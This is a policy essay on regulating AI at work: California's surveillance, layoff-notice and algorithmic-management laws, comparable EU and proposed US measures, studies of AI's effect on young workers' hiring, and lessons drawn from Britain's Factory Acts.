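AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) is much narrower than the April 2026 version, which also restricted facial recognition and banned tools that infer whether someone takes part in union activity. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed workers' right to sue.

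California's AB 1331 prohibits surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms. It lets employees leave tracking devices outside, with some exceptions, but an employer can still record when someone goes in and comes out (GovBuddy, *AB 1331*, 2026). An earlier version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. California already banned audio and video recording in workplace restrooms and changing rooms, so the new law mainly adds a ban on other kinds of tracking.

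Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the package a breakthrough because employers had faced "literally no rules of the road" (Merchant 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Her quote slightly overstates the change, since discrimination law and a state law on warehouse quotas already applied. She also said much more remained to be done.

### Who will enforce the California laws

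The Labor Commissioner can investigate complaints, issue citations and sue under all three laws. Public prosecutors, such as the state attorney general and city attorneys, can also sue, and a court can award punitive damages and legal fees. Another California statute lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many breaches of the Labor Code, and the courts may have to decide whether it covers these three laws.

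None of the three laws gives the Commissioner a specific power to inspect software or requires employers to keep the scores used in a decision. The Commissioner has general powers to enter workplaces and demand information, but an investigator needs to know what to ask for. SB 7 would have helped by requiring a list of systems.

The Commissioner's office was already struggling with its ordinary work, mainly claims for unpaid wages. CalMatters (2024) reported a backlog of 47,000 claims, which were taking six times as long as the four months state law allows. The California State Auditor's report, *The California Labor Commissioner's Office* (2024), blamed inadequate staffing and poor oversight. At a legislative hearing on the audit, Assemblymember Gregg Hart said that 45 per cent of posts were vacant in some field offices, according to a CalMatters transcript. In July 2026, the legal aid group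 California Rural Legal Assistance published *Justice Denied*, a report on the continuing delays.

Enforcing the new laws would be unfamiliar work for the Commissioner. Enforcing SB 947 would probably cost at least millions of dollars a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 947* (2026). The Assembly's fiscal analysis of AB 1883 also gave a possible cost in the millions and noted that the bill fell outside the Commissioner's usual field. The state Department of Justice did not expect to bring cases under that bill. These estimates were for earlier versions that required the Commissioner to act. The signed laws only allow the Commissioner to act, and none includes money for doing so.

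The $500 penalty is also small. Suppose a careful review of a dismissal takes a manager five hours at $50 an hour, or $250. An employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to be fined for at least half of those it skipped. Damages, legal fees and bad publicity could change that calculation, but only if somebody brings a case.

### What a human reviewer can miss

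A reviewer can catch some obvious mistakes, such as a score that belongs to another worker or a drop in output during sick leave. But SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it. If a van's camera wrongly records that a driver was following too closely, that record will match the driver's low score. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as the full video or the driver's account, to find the mistake, and the law does not require the reviewer to seek it.

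The reviewer may also confirm that a worker missed a target without asking whether the target was safe. If a warehouse worker was too slow because she followed the safety rules, the reviewer could still accurately find that she missed her target. The law's review covers her dismissal but not the pace that led to it.

Reviewing cases one at a time can miss problems such as discrimination. Suppose a firm has two warehouses with 100 workers each, and ten people in each break the same rule. The software monitors the first warehouse more closely and catches eight people there, but only two in the second. A reviewer checks all ten cases and finds them accurate. Yet workers in the first warehouse are four times as likely to lose their jobs for the same conduct. If most workers in the first warehouse belong to one ethnic group, the firm may be discriminating.

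An employer can also argue that the review rule does not apply because a manager treated the score as one factor among several. It helps that the employer must prove it did not rely mainly on the software, but a manager's signature looks the same whether he investigated for a day or clicked "approve" after ten seconds. The factory inspectors had a similar problem with relays until Parliament replaced a count of each worker's hours with fixed working times that anyone could check.

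### New Jersey's FAIR Act

New Jersey's unions are seeking a broader law. Their Fair AI Regulations Act would require employers to disclose productivity quotas and would ban dangerous ones, according to FAIR Act NJ's *AI is changing the workplace* (2026), the state AFL-CIO's campaign page. It would also restrict off-duty surveillance, require humans to be responsible for hiring and firing, and require audits of AI systems. Public employees whose jobs AI threatens would get a say, along with retraining and displacement benefits.

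The quotas and audits address problems that someone reviewing one dismissal at a time could miss. The bill would also give workers and unions a way to challenge automated systems, but the campaign's summary does not name an enforcement agency, a penalty or a budget. At the end of September 2026 the unions were still trying to get the bill passed.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. Many of its rules on algorithmic management apply even to those who are self-employed, whom SB 947 does not cover.

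Platforms must not process data on workers' emotional states or private conversations, or use data to predict whether workers will organise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must normally answer the review request within two weeks. Platforms must also assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. These assessments give people a chance to notice patterns across many decisions, such as the difference between the two warehouses.

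The directive also gives outsiders more access. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives how automated systems affect working conditions, and must give national authorities the same information on request. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert to study the systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert. Courts can order a platform to hand over evidence.

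| | Access to software and records | Who can bring a case | Penalty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employees can get a description of their data; no specific power to inspect software | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | $500 per violation, plus any court award | No money in the law |
| AB 1883 and AB 1331 | No specific power to inspect software | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Up to $500 per violation, plus any court award | No money in the laws |
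| FAIR Act, proposed | Audits of AI systems | Workers and unions could challenge systems | Not in the campaign's summary | Not in the campaign's summary |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers, representatives and authorities can demand information | Workers and authorities, with a role for representatives under national law | For breaches of the data rules, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Each country decides |

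National data protection authorities enforce most of the rules on algorithms, while labour authorities and courts deal with employment status. The directive requires countries to train officials and give them access to technical expertise, but it does not specify how many inspectors a country must have. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so if a country misses the deadline, riders there may have to wait for their new rights, although the European Commission can take the government to court.

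The directive does not cover ordinary offices or warehouses. Other EU laws protect some workers there, and one has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of the House, two from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not affect laws on how people use or deploy them.

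On that wording, SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331 would survive, because they regulate what employers do with software. The FAIR Act's quotas and limits on surveillance should also survive. Its audits would be more open to challenge if they required developers to change how they build or test a model.

Supporters say the draft would protect workers and create a clear national framework without holding back innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replied that it would stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risks but opposed its preemption of state law. Some critics thought the preemption provision would reach further in practice than its sponsors suggested.

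By November there was another proposal, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute objected that the bill would override local, state and tribal powers over technology companies and speed up data centre construction, which unions disagree about. It did not mention workplace rules in its three main objections. The bill's effect on laws like SB 947 would depend on how broadly Congress worded the preemption clause.

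## Coalitions over jobs lost to AI

California's SB 947 gives some protection to workers whom software flags for dismissal, but none to workers whose employers automate their work. People who want laws to protect workers from automation first have to show how much work AI is taking over, which economists disagree about.

### What the studies find

Three Stanford economists have tracked employment using payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. They sort occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms. The estimate allows for shocks to particular firms, so a few employers having a bad year cannot explain it. The August 2026 revision, with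 records for millions of workers up to June 2026, put the gap at 19 per cent.

The 19 per cent gap measures how employment of young workers changed in the exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, not the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment had risen by 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations, it would have fallen by 11 per cent in the exposed ones. If it had risen by 25 per cent in the less exposed occupations, it would have risen slightly in the exposed ones too.

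The economists found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mainly use it to help workers.

The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. The economists call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

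French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is always highest from June to August, so they compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people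 who had no degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

These results do not necessarily conflict. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. Household surveys also reach few recent graduates, so they could miss a modest rise in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu list four recent studies that find sizeable effects and four that find limited effects or other explanations. There is fairly good evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

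Another approach is to ask workers. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 per cent reported a promotion or advancement related to it. Those who lost jobs may not know why their employers let them go, and the figure leaves out people who were never hired in the first place.

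### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. They cited it for 54,694 cuts in the same period of 2025.

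The firm has counted about 214,000 cuts since 2023. The survey's three per cent, applied to roughly 160 million American workers, would be nearly five million, more than twenty times as many. The firm misses cuts that nobody announces, and the survey relies on guesses, so the true number could be far from both figures.

Employers may exaggerate AI's part in job cuts. *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers. Of these, 59 per cent admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders". A company sounds more promising to investors when it says it has automated work than when it says it hired too many people or lost customers.

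Even an honest announcement that AI led to layoffs can mean either that AI is supposed to do the work or that the company is cutting staff to help pay for AI. When Jack Dorsey cut 40 per cent of the staff at his payments company, Block, he said AI tools and smaller teams allowed a new way of working. Oracle laid off 30,000 people to help pay for AI infrastructure, according to the committee.

Employers seem to give governments a different answer. In 2025 New York began asking employers, in the notices they must file before mass layoffs, whether AI was a reason. Giella reports that a year later no notice had cited it. An employer gains little by telling a labour department that software replaced its staff, and may attract bad publicity or new regulation. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the question will be only a formality without clear guidance on what counts.

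### SB 951 and other reporting laws

Before SB 951, California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of closures, long-distance relocations, and layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 workers. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) requires more detail when AI or other automation caused the action "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must state how many layoffs are substantially due to automation, in which occupations and places, which functions will be automated, and what type of system will perform them. The Employment Development Department, the state's jobs agency, must publish quarterly summaries.

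The words "substantial part" matter because layoffs rarely have a single cause. Suppose a firm dismisses 60 clerks. Falling orders would have eliminated 40 of the jobs anyway, and software has taken over the work of the other 20. If the firm had to report only layoffs that AI caused "in whole", it would report nothing. Under the signed law it should probably report 20, but a manager who blames falling orders could report none.

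The bill used the stricter standard until July. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that nobody could prove what that standard required. The committee agreed and broadened the wording, a change the association is very unlikely to have wanted.

Employers did better on the rest of the bill. The April version would have required 90 days' notice, barred employers from dismissing affected workers during that time and made employers report when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). A later version would have given displaced workers at larger employers the first right to bid for other posts there. None of these provisions survived. In place of the hiring notices, the department must send legislators one report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

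Layoff notices don't record cuts in hiring. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since the payroll studies suggest that AI affects young people mainly through hiring. A firm that cuts its yearly recruitment of trainees from 100 to 20 without dismissing anyone files no notice. The law also excludes contractors and anyone who has worked for the employer for less than six of the past twelve months.

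Legislators also did not add a penalty for an employer that omits AI from a layoff notice. The law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, notes that the existing thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same. The Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books, but they may not show why managers chose to cut a team.

Connecticut added AI to its layoff notices in 2026. That August, two New York legislators and a labor coalition urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a wider reporting law (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley have proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Another bipartisan pair, Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, sponsor the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on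 AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

| Measure | What it would count | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 951, signed | Jobs that employers say automation replaced, in large layoffs and closures | Small layoffs, contractors, people never hired |
| New York's layoff notices, in use | Mass layoffs that employers link to AI | The same, and so far every layoff |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act, unsigned in August 2026 | Private employers' reports on how AI affects their workforce and practices | Effects that employers do not recognise or admit |
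| Clarity Act, proposed | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies; its House sponsors also want data on hiring and retraining | Layoffs that employers attribute to something else |
| PREPARE Act, proposed | Survey answers on AI use, workers' moves between jobs, AI's part in mass layoffs, and data that companies volunteer | Firms that keep their data private |

The most useful evidence might come from measures that don't ask employers why jobs were lost. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the government should link firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then compare hiring for the same job at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the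 comparison would include any drop in the hiring of trainees.

### Where the unions and companies stand

Construction unions have the clearest reason to welcome the AI boom. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while other private construction, excluding housing, shrank by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. In an August article, Don Slaiman of an electricians' local in the Washington area urged the public to support data centres if it wanted to "continue to enjoy using Instagram and Waze" or talk to chatbots.

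Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in September that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. His members, such as clerks, may lose their jobs to the AI that runs in data centres, while the electricians who build them can move on to the next one.

Creative workers have a similar fear. A musicians' union local supported SB 951, and the committee's analysis cites a forecast that film and television creators could lose up to 21 per cent of their revenue to AI by 2028. The forecast comes from a study published by an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, whose members have an interest in being paid for the use of their work.

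It is less clear which side teachers' unions are on. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, has said the union does not support a national moratorium on building data centres. But she supports a new tax on the industry, so the companies cannot depend on the union as an ally despite the partnership.

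Leaders of AI developers have predicted large job losses. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", though in 2026 he said he had expected more displacement by then. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Developers' predictions of mass job losses are poor evidence, since a developer that makes them is also advertising how capable its product is.

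Employers that adopt AI want to keep their freedom to reorganise. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed SB 951, arguing that legislators should wait for the review of layoff notices that Governor Newsom had ordered in May. Bankers, grocers, hospitals and farmers joined the opposition.

Local opponents of data centres are the most visible part of the resistance to AI. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and several local measures against data centres succeeded in the November 2026 elections. But residents who object to a data centre nearby may not care about clerks' jobs, and might be satisfied if the company built it somewhere else.

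These divisions make it hard for the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to take a side on data centres. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reports that the federation published principles for "worker-centered" AI in October 2025. A year later, some building trades unions formed a separate coalition with businesses to seek "common-sense" rules for data centres, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

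The unions agree more easily about workers than about buildings. Electricians lose nothing from a notice law such as SB 951, and California's building trades council supported it alongside the nurses, teachers and musicians. Two associations of construction contractors opposed it. The AFL-CIO and the AFT have also signed a joint letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, urging Congress to act for workers and communities. The other signatories include an interfaith investors' group, civil rights organisations, and two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. These groups have different reasons to want AI regulated, which makes them a possible coalition, although signing a letter commits them to much less than supporting a specific Bill would.

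### Who would pay for each remedy

Several remedies for displacement are now under discussion. The last two columns of the table combine positions that groups have declared with positions inferred from their interests.

| Remedy | Who pays first | Who could support it | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Employers and the state, both modestly | Most unions, including construction unions | Employers' associations |
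| Retraining and income support | Taxpayers, and employers through payroll taxes | Unions; AI companies, if others pay | Opponents of higher public spending |
| A levy on AI companies | AI companies, then perhaps their customers | Teachers, Teamsters, some food workers | AI companies and heavy users of AI |
| Sectoral bargaining | Employers in the industry | Unions; employers with good standards already | Non-union employers |
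| Shorter hours | Employers if weekly pay is kept, workers if it falls | Workers who want more free time | Employers |
| Limits on automation | Employers, customers and sometimes builders | Threatened occupations; opponents of data centres | Developers, adopters and construction unions |

Requiring employers to give notice of layoffs is cheap for the state. The state's jobs agency expected an earlier version of SB 951 to cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026). Notice gives a worker two months to look for another job, but it does not provide money, training or a new job. Employers also object to extra duties for AI layoffs that do not apply when they dismiss the same number of people for other reasons.

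Retraining and income support are the most common proposals in Congress. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many recent bills focus on training. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, instead of the usual maximum of 26.

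At an assumed benefit of $400 a week, 26 more weeks would cost $10,400 for each person who used them all, or $10.4 billion for a million people. One advantage is that nobody has to prove AI caused a particular job loss. But AI could badly harm one occupation without raising the overall unemployment rate to 8.5 per cent. Ordinary unemployment insurance also requires past earnings, so young people who never get a first job would receive support only if Wyden's wider coverage included them.

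Another problem with retraining is that somebody must know which jobs will last. The royal commission on the handloom weavers also advised workers to move to other trades, but many had nowhere to go. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skills rather than degrees, told the Senate subcommittee that automation could remove the tasks through which junior staff learn to become managers. A course cannot easily replace several years of such work.

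**A levy** on the AI industry would pay for the AI Horizon Fund proposed in Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act. Endorsements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) describe spending on training, apprenticeships, paid work that leads to a credential, national service jobs and stronger unemployment benefits. The service jobs could give beginners the experience that employers no longer offer them.

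The bill's supporters already resemble a coalition. They include the Teamsters, a food workers' local in Arizona, civil rights leader Al Sharpton, the president of Arizona State University and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Weingarten welcomes what she calls "a Big Tech tax", which would fall on the kind of companies that help to train her members. Universities and unions could also expect to run some of the training, so their interest in the fund is practical as well as principled.

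A levy on all AI sales would also tax uses that help workers. AI companies could pass the cost on to a hospital that uses AI to assist its nurses as well as to an insurer that uses it to replace clerks. Congress could instead tax each job replaced, but that tax would be much harder to collect, because officials would have to decide which jobs AI had replaced, and employers would have a new reason to deny that AI had replaced anyone.

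**Sectoral bargaining** means unions negotiate common standards for a whole industry rather than one workplace, as Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* explains. An agreement could require every insurer to retrain clerks before replacing them, so no insurer could undercut the rest by skipping the retraining. John Fielden wanted a ten-hour law partly to prevent this kind of undercutting. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough by itself. Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests boards with three parties, usually government, employers and workers, as another way to set standards.

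Unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement through ordinary bargaining, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the AFL-CIO's technology institute. The paper recommends that Congress pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organise. But the workers most exposed to AI are often the least unionised. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* acknowledges this difficulty and urges unions to organise them. Unions also answer to people who already have jobs. An agreement that makes current staff expensive to dismiss could lead employers to hire even fewer beginners, unless it also reserves places for them.

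**Shorter hours** would spread the remaining work among more people, but any rise in output per hour would reduce the number of new jobs, as with the ten-hour day. Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 would create no new jobs if AI raised output per hour by 25 per cent. If employers had to keep weekly pay the same, each hour of work would cost them 25 per cent more, giving them another reason to automate.

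**Limits on automation** protect existing jobs most directly. American dockworkers have won a contract that rules out full automation of some port operations, and screen actors have won a right to be consulted and paid when a studio creates an AI likeness of them. Both groups had unusual bargaining power, because a shipping company cannot move a port and audiences know the actors by name. An insurer, by contrast, can avoid a limit by sending its claims to a contractor or another country, where software may process them without breaching the agreement. A strict limit would also give customers slower or more expensive service.

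Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a broader limit, a national moratorium on building data centres. It could unite office workers who fear replacement with residents who do not want the buildings nearby, but construction unions are already fighting similar state measures. The moratorium would also leave existing data centres running, so employers could still use them to replace clerks, while electricians who build new ones would lose work immediately.

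## Which factory-era lessons apply to AI

The case for expecting AI at work to get its own Factory Acts rests on six premises about what happened in Britain:

1. Moral concern and material interest supported the same law.
2. Employers disagreed with each other.
3. Public inquiries supplied evidence.
4. The victims were easy to identify.
5. Officials could inspect the workplaces.
6. Campaigners had decades to learn from their failures.

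The argument that similar laws will follow wherever these conditions hold needs a seventh premise, that campaigners ask for a remedy legislators are prepared to grant. The handloom weavers had most of the same conditions, including sympathetic employers and a supportive select committee, but they failed mainly because they wanted Parliament to set adult wages.

| Condition | Handloom weavers | Software that manages workers | AI that replaces workers |
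|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern joined to material interest | Yes, but with few allies in Parliament | Yes | Partly |
| Divided employers | Yes | Little sign so far | Little sign so far |
| Public inquiries | Yes | Hearings and surveys | Hearings, with disputed data |
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| Workplaces open to inspection | No | Yes, if officials can get the records | Only in part |
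| Time to learn | About thirty years | A few years so far | A few years so far |
| A remedy legislators will grant | No | Yes | Yes for income support, doubtful for limits on automation |

### How well the conditions hold today

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 52 per cent of American workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. But these workers are in many occupations and want different things. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could ally with opponents of data centres, because AI companies need construction workers and would have to listen to their demands about job protection. That would require electricians to risk their own wages to protect clerks in another union.

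The biggest gap in the coalition is employer support. None of SB 947's registered supporters was an employer, and no American company has yet campaigned to regulate its own industry as the mill owner John Fielden did. Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, is a possible candidate. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) reports that the company reached an agreement with a union federation over surveillance after people accused it of trying to monitor staff in their homes. A company that has accepted such limits has a reason to want its competitors to accept them too.

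The evidence about monitoring has some of the same faults as Michael Sadler's evidence. Ameenah Salaam of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) described a survey of nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members, carried out with Cornell and McMaster universities. Majorities reported a wide variety of AI tools at work. According to NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing*, most felt the tools sped up their work and expanded monitoring and discipline. The witness who told Congress this was a telephone technician, so he was passing on other people's experience. The survey also covered only union members, who may be unhappier or better informed than other call-centre staff.

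Workers who speak out still take risks. In *The Price Workers Pay for Speaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, the union CWA accuses the call-centre company Concentrix of firing two workers who had spoken out about conditions. The union has filed charges with the federal labour board.

Inspection could work well for monitoring, because the software records its own activity in far more detail than a mill register recorded work. Inspectors would need the power to demand those records and the skill to read them. Australia may provide a test, since its government has promised AI legislation with a dedicated regulator, according to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Job displacement is harder to inspect, because payroll records don't show why a job has gone.

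### What Acemoglu, Johnson and Frey infer

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to argue against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that any technology that raises output per worker will also raise wages. Wages depend on what an employer gains by hiring one more person, and that can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose an office receives 100 claims a day and ten clerks handle ten each. If one clerk leaves, ten claims go undone. With new software, each clerk can handle 25 claims, so four clerks can handle them all. Output per clerk has more than doubled, but the office would gain nothing by hiring a fifth.

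In "Learning from Ricardo and Thompson" (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson conclude that workers gain from new technology only if it creates new tasks or enough demand for labour elsewhere, and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. British workers lacked both conditions in 1820. Their position improved after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work and both unions and the electorate grew. AI could weaken workers on both counts, by automating tasks and by making it cheaper to monitor the people who remain.

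This account is persuasive about wages but explains the Factory Acts less well. Political power mattered, but mill workers, who lacked the vote, still won the ten-hour law of 1847 by finding allies who had it.

In their paper with the economist David Autor, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that employers sometimes automate even when it makes the economy less productive. In an invented example, a worker produces $30 of value an hour and earns $26, though she could earn only $18 elsewhere. Software would produce $27 of value an hour and cost $20. The employer buys the software because it raises his profit from $4 an hour to $7. But the economy's net gain falls from $12 an hour, which is her output minus what she could earn elsewhere, to $7.

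Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage "pro-worker" AI, which makes people's skills more valuable. Their nine policy directions include taxing labour and software more equally, giving workers a say in how AI develops and using safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring. Most of these proposals would try to change which machines get built. That has no precedent in the factory history, because the Factory Acts regulated how owners used machines.

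The Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey worries more about a backlash. In *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* (2019), he wrote that the Luddites were right to expect no benefit from the machines, and that the main difference today is that people who lose out can vote. He feared that they would vote to block useful technology, and wanted governments to soften the disruption first.

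At Davos in 2026, Frey told a World Economic Forum podcast that the benefits of the factory system took about seven decades to reach most people. Democracies have better means of correcting themselves, he said, but the American response to the monopolies and corruption of the late nineteenth century still took decades. He also said Britons without property "voted with sticks and stones". That remark leaves out the petitions and committees of the ten-hours movement, which won more than the machine-breakers did.

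Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, puts less weight on what the technology can do. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new machines as leverage over workers. If he is right, an employer could hold down pay by threatening to automate jobs that AI cannot yet do.

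### Critics of the comparison

Some critics dispute the history. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a think tank that favours rapid innovation, argues that wages grew slowly because there was little growth to share. It puts labour productivity growth below 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830. Frey's own figure, a 46 per cent rise in output per worker between 1770 and 1840, comes to only about 0.5 per cent a year.

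The dispute over average wages remains open. Acemoglu and Johnson cite estimates that real wages across the economy rose by 8 to 40 per cent between 1770 and 1833, though they think wages rose little before the 1810s. The answer matters for forecasts about AI and pay, but much less for the Factory Acts, because a child could be working too long whether or not the average wage was rising. Weavers' wages collapsed on any estimate of the average.

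Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* draws the opposite lesson from the Luddites. It argues that they lost because far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost a craft, and that the public may likewise care more about cheaper legal advice than about the careers of junior lawyers. The article concedes that the professionals AI threatens have much more political influence than croppers did. Its argument is strong against campaigns to stop AI from replacing people, but it hardly applies to limits on monitoring, because customers gain less from an exhausted worker than from a cheaper service, and the ten-hours movement succeeded without asking anyone to give up a machine.

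Economists have also criticised the idea of steering AI. Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, doubts that anyone knows what the term means. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for Washington to plan. This objection has force, since an AI tool that helps a nurse do a doctor's work is good for the nurse but perhaps bad for the doctor. However, a rule about surveillance or dismissal requires no forecast about the technology, so the objection does not apply to it.

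The most serious criticism concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any cognitive task. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the economist Anton Korinek says that AGI could leave people with few economic roles. The weavers' children could find work in mills and on railways, but after AGI there might be no equivalent. Retraining would then be of little use, and governments might have to consider a basic income. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues thought AGI was distant. AI has advanced quickly since then, so relying on that judgement is riskier now.

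### Speed, borders and scattered workers

Parliament took 31 years to get from the first Factory Act to the first salaried inspectors. AI is changing too fast for a delay that long, but legislators can also move faster than they used to. California turned a vetoed bill into a law in less than a year. The greater danger is a rule that names a particular technique and is out of date before it takes effect. The fixed working day of 1850 still worked when mills bought faster machines, because it regulated when people worked, whatever machines they used.

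Software also crosses borders much more easily than a mill could. Frey notes that an accountant in New York earns about ten times as much as one in Manila, and he expects AI to narrow the difference in what they can do. Call centres have already moved, and Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Workers there earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, against an American average of $2,866.

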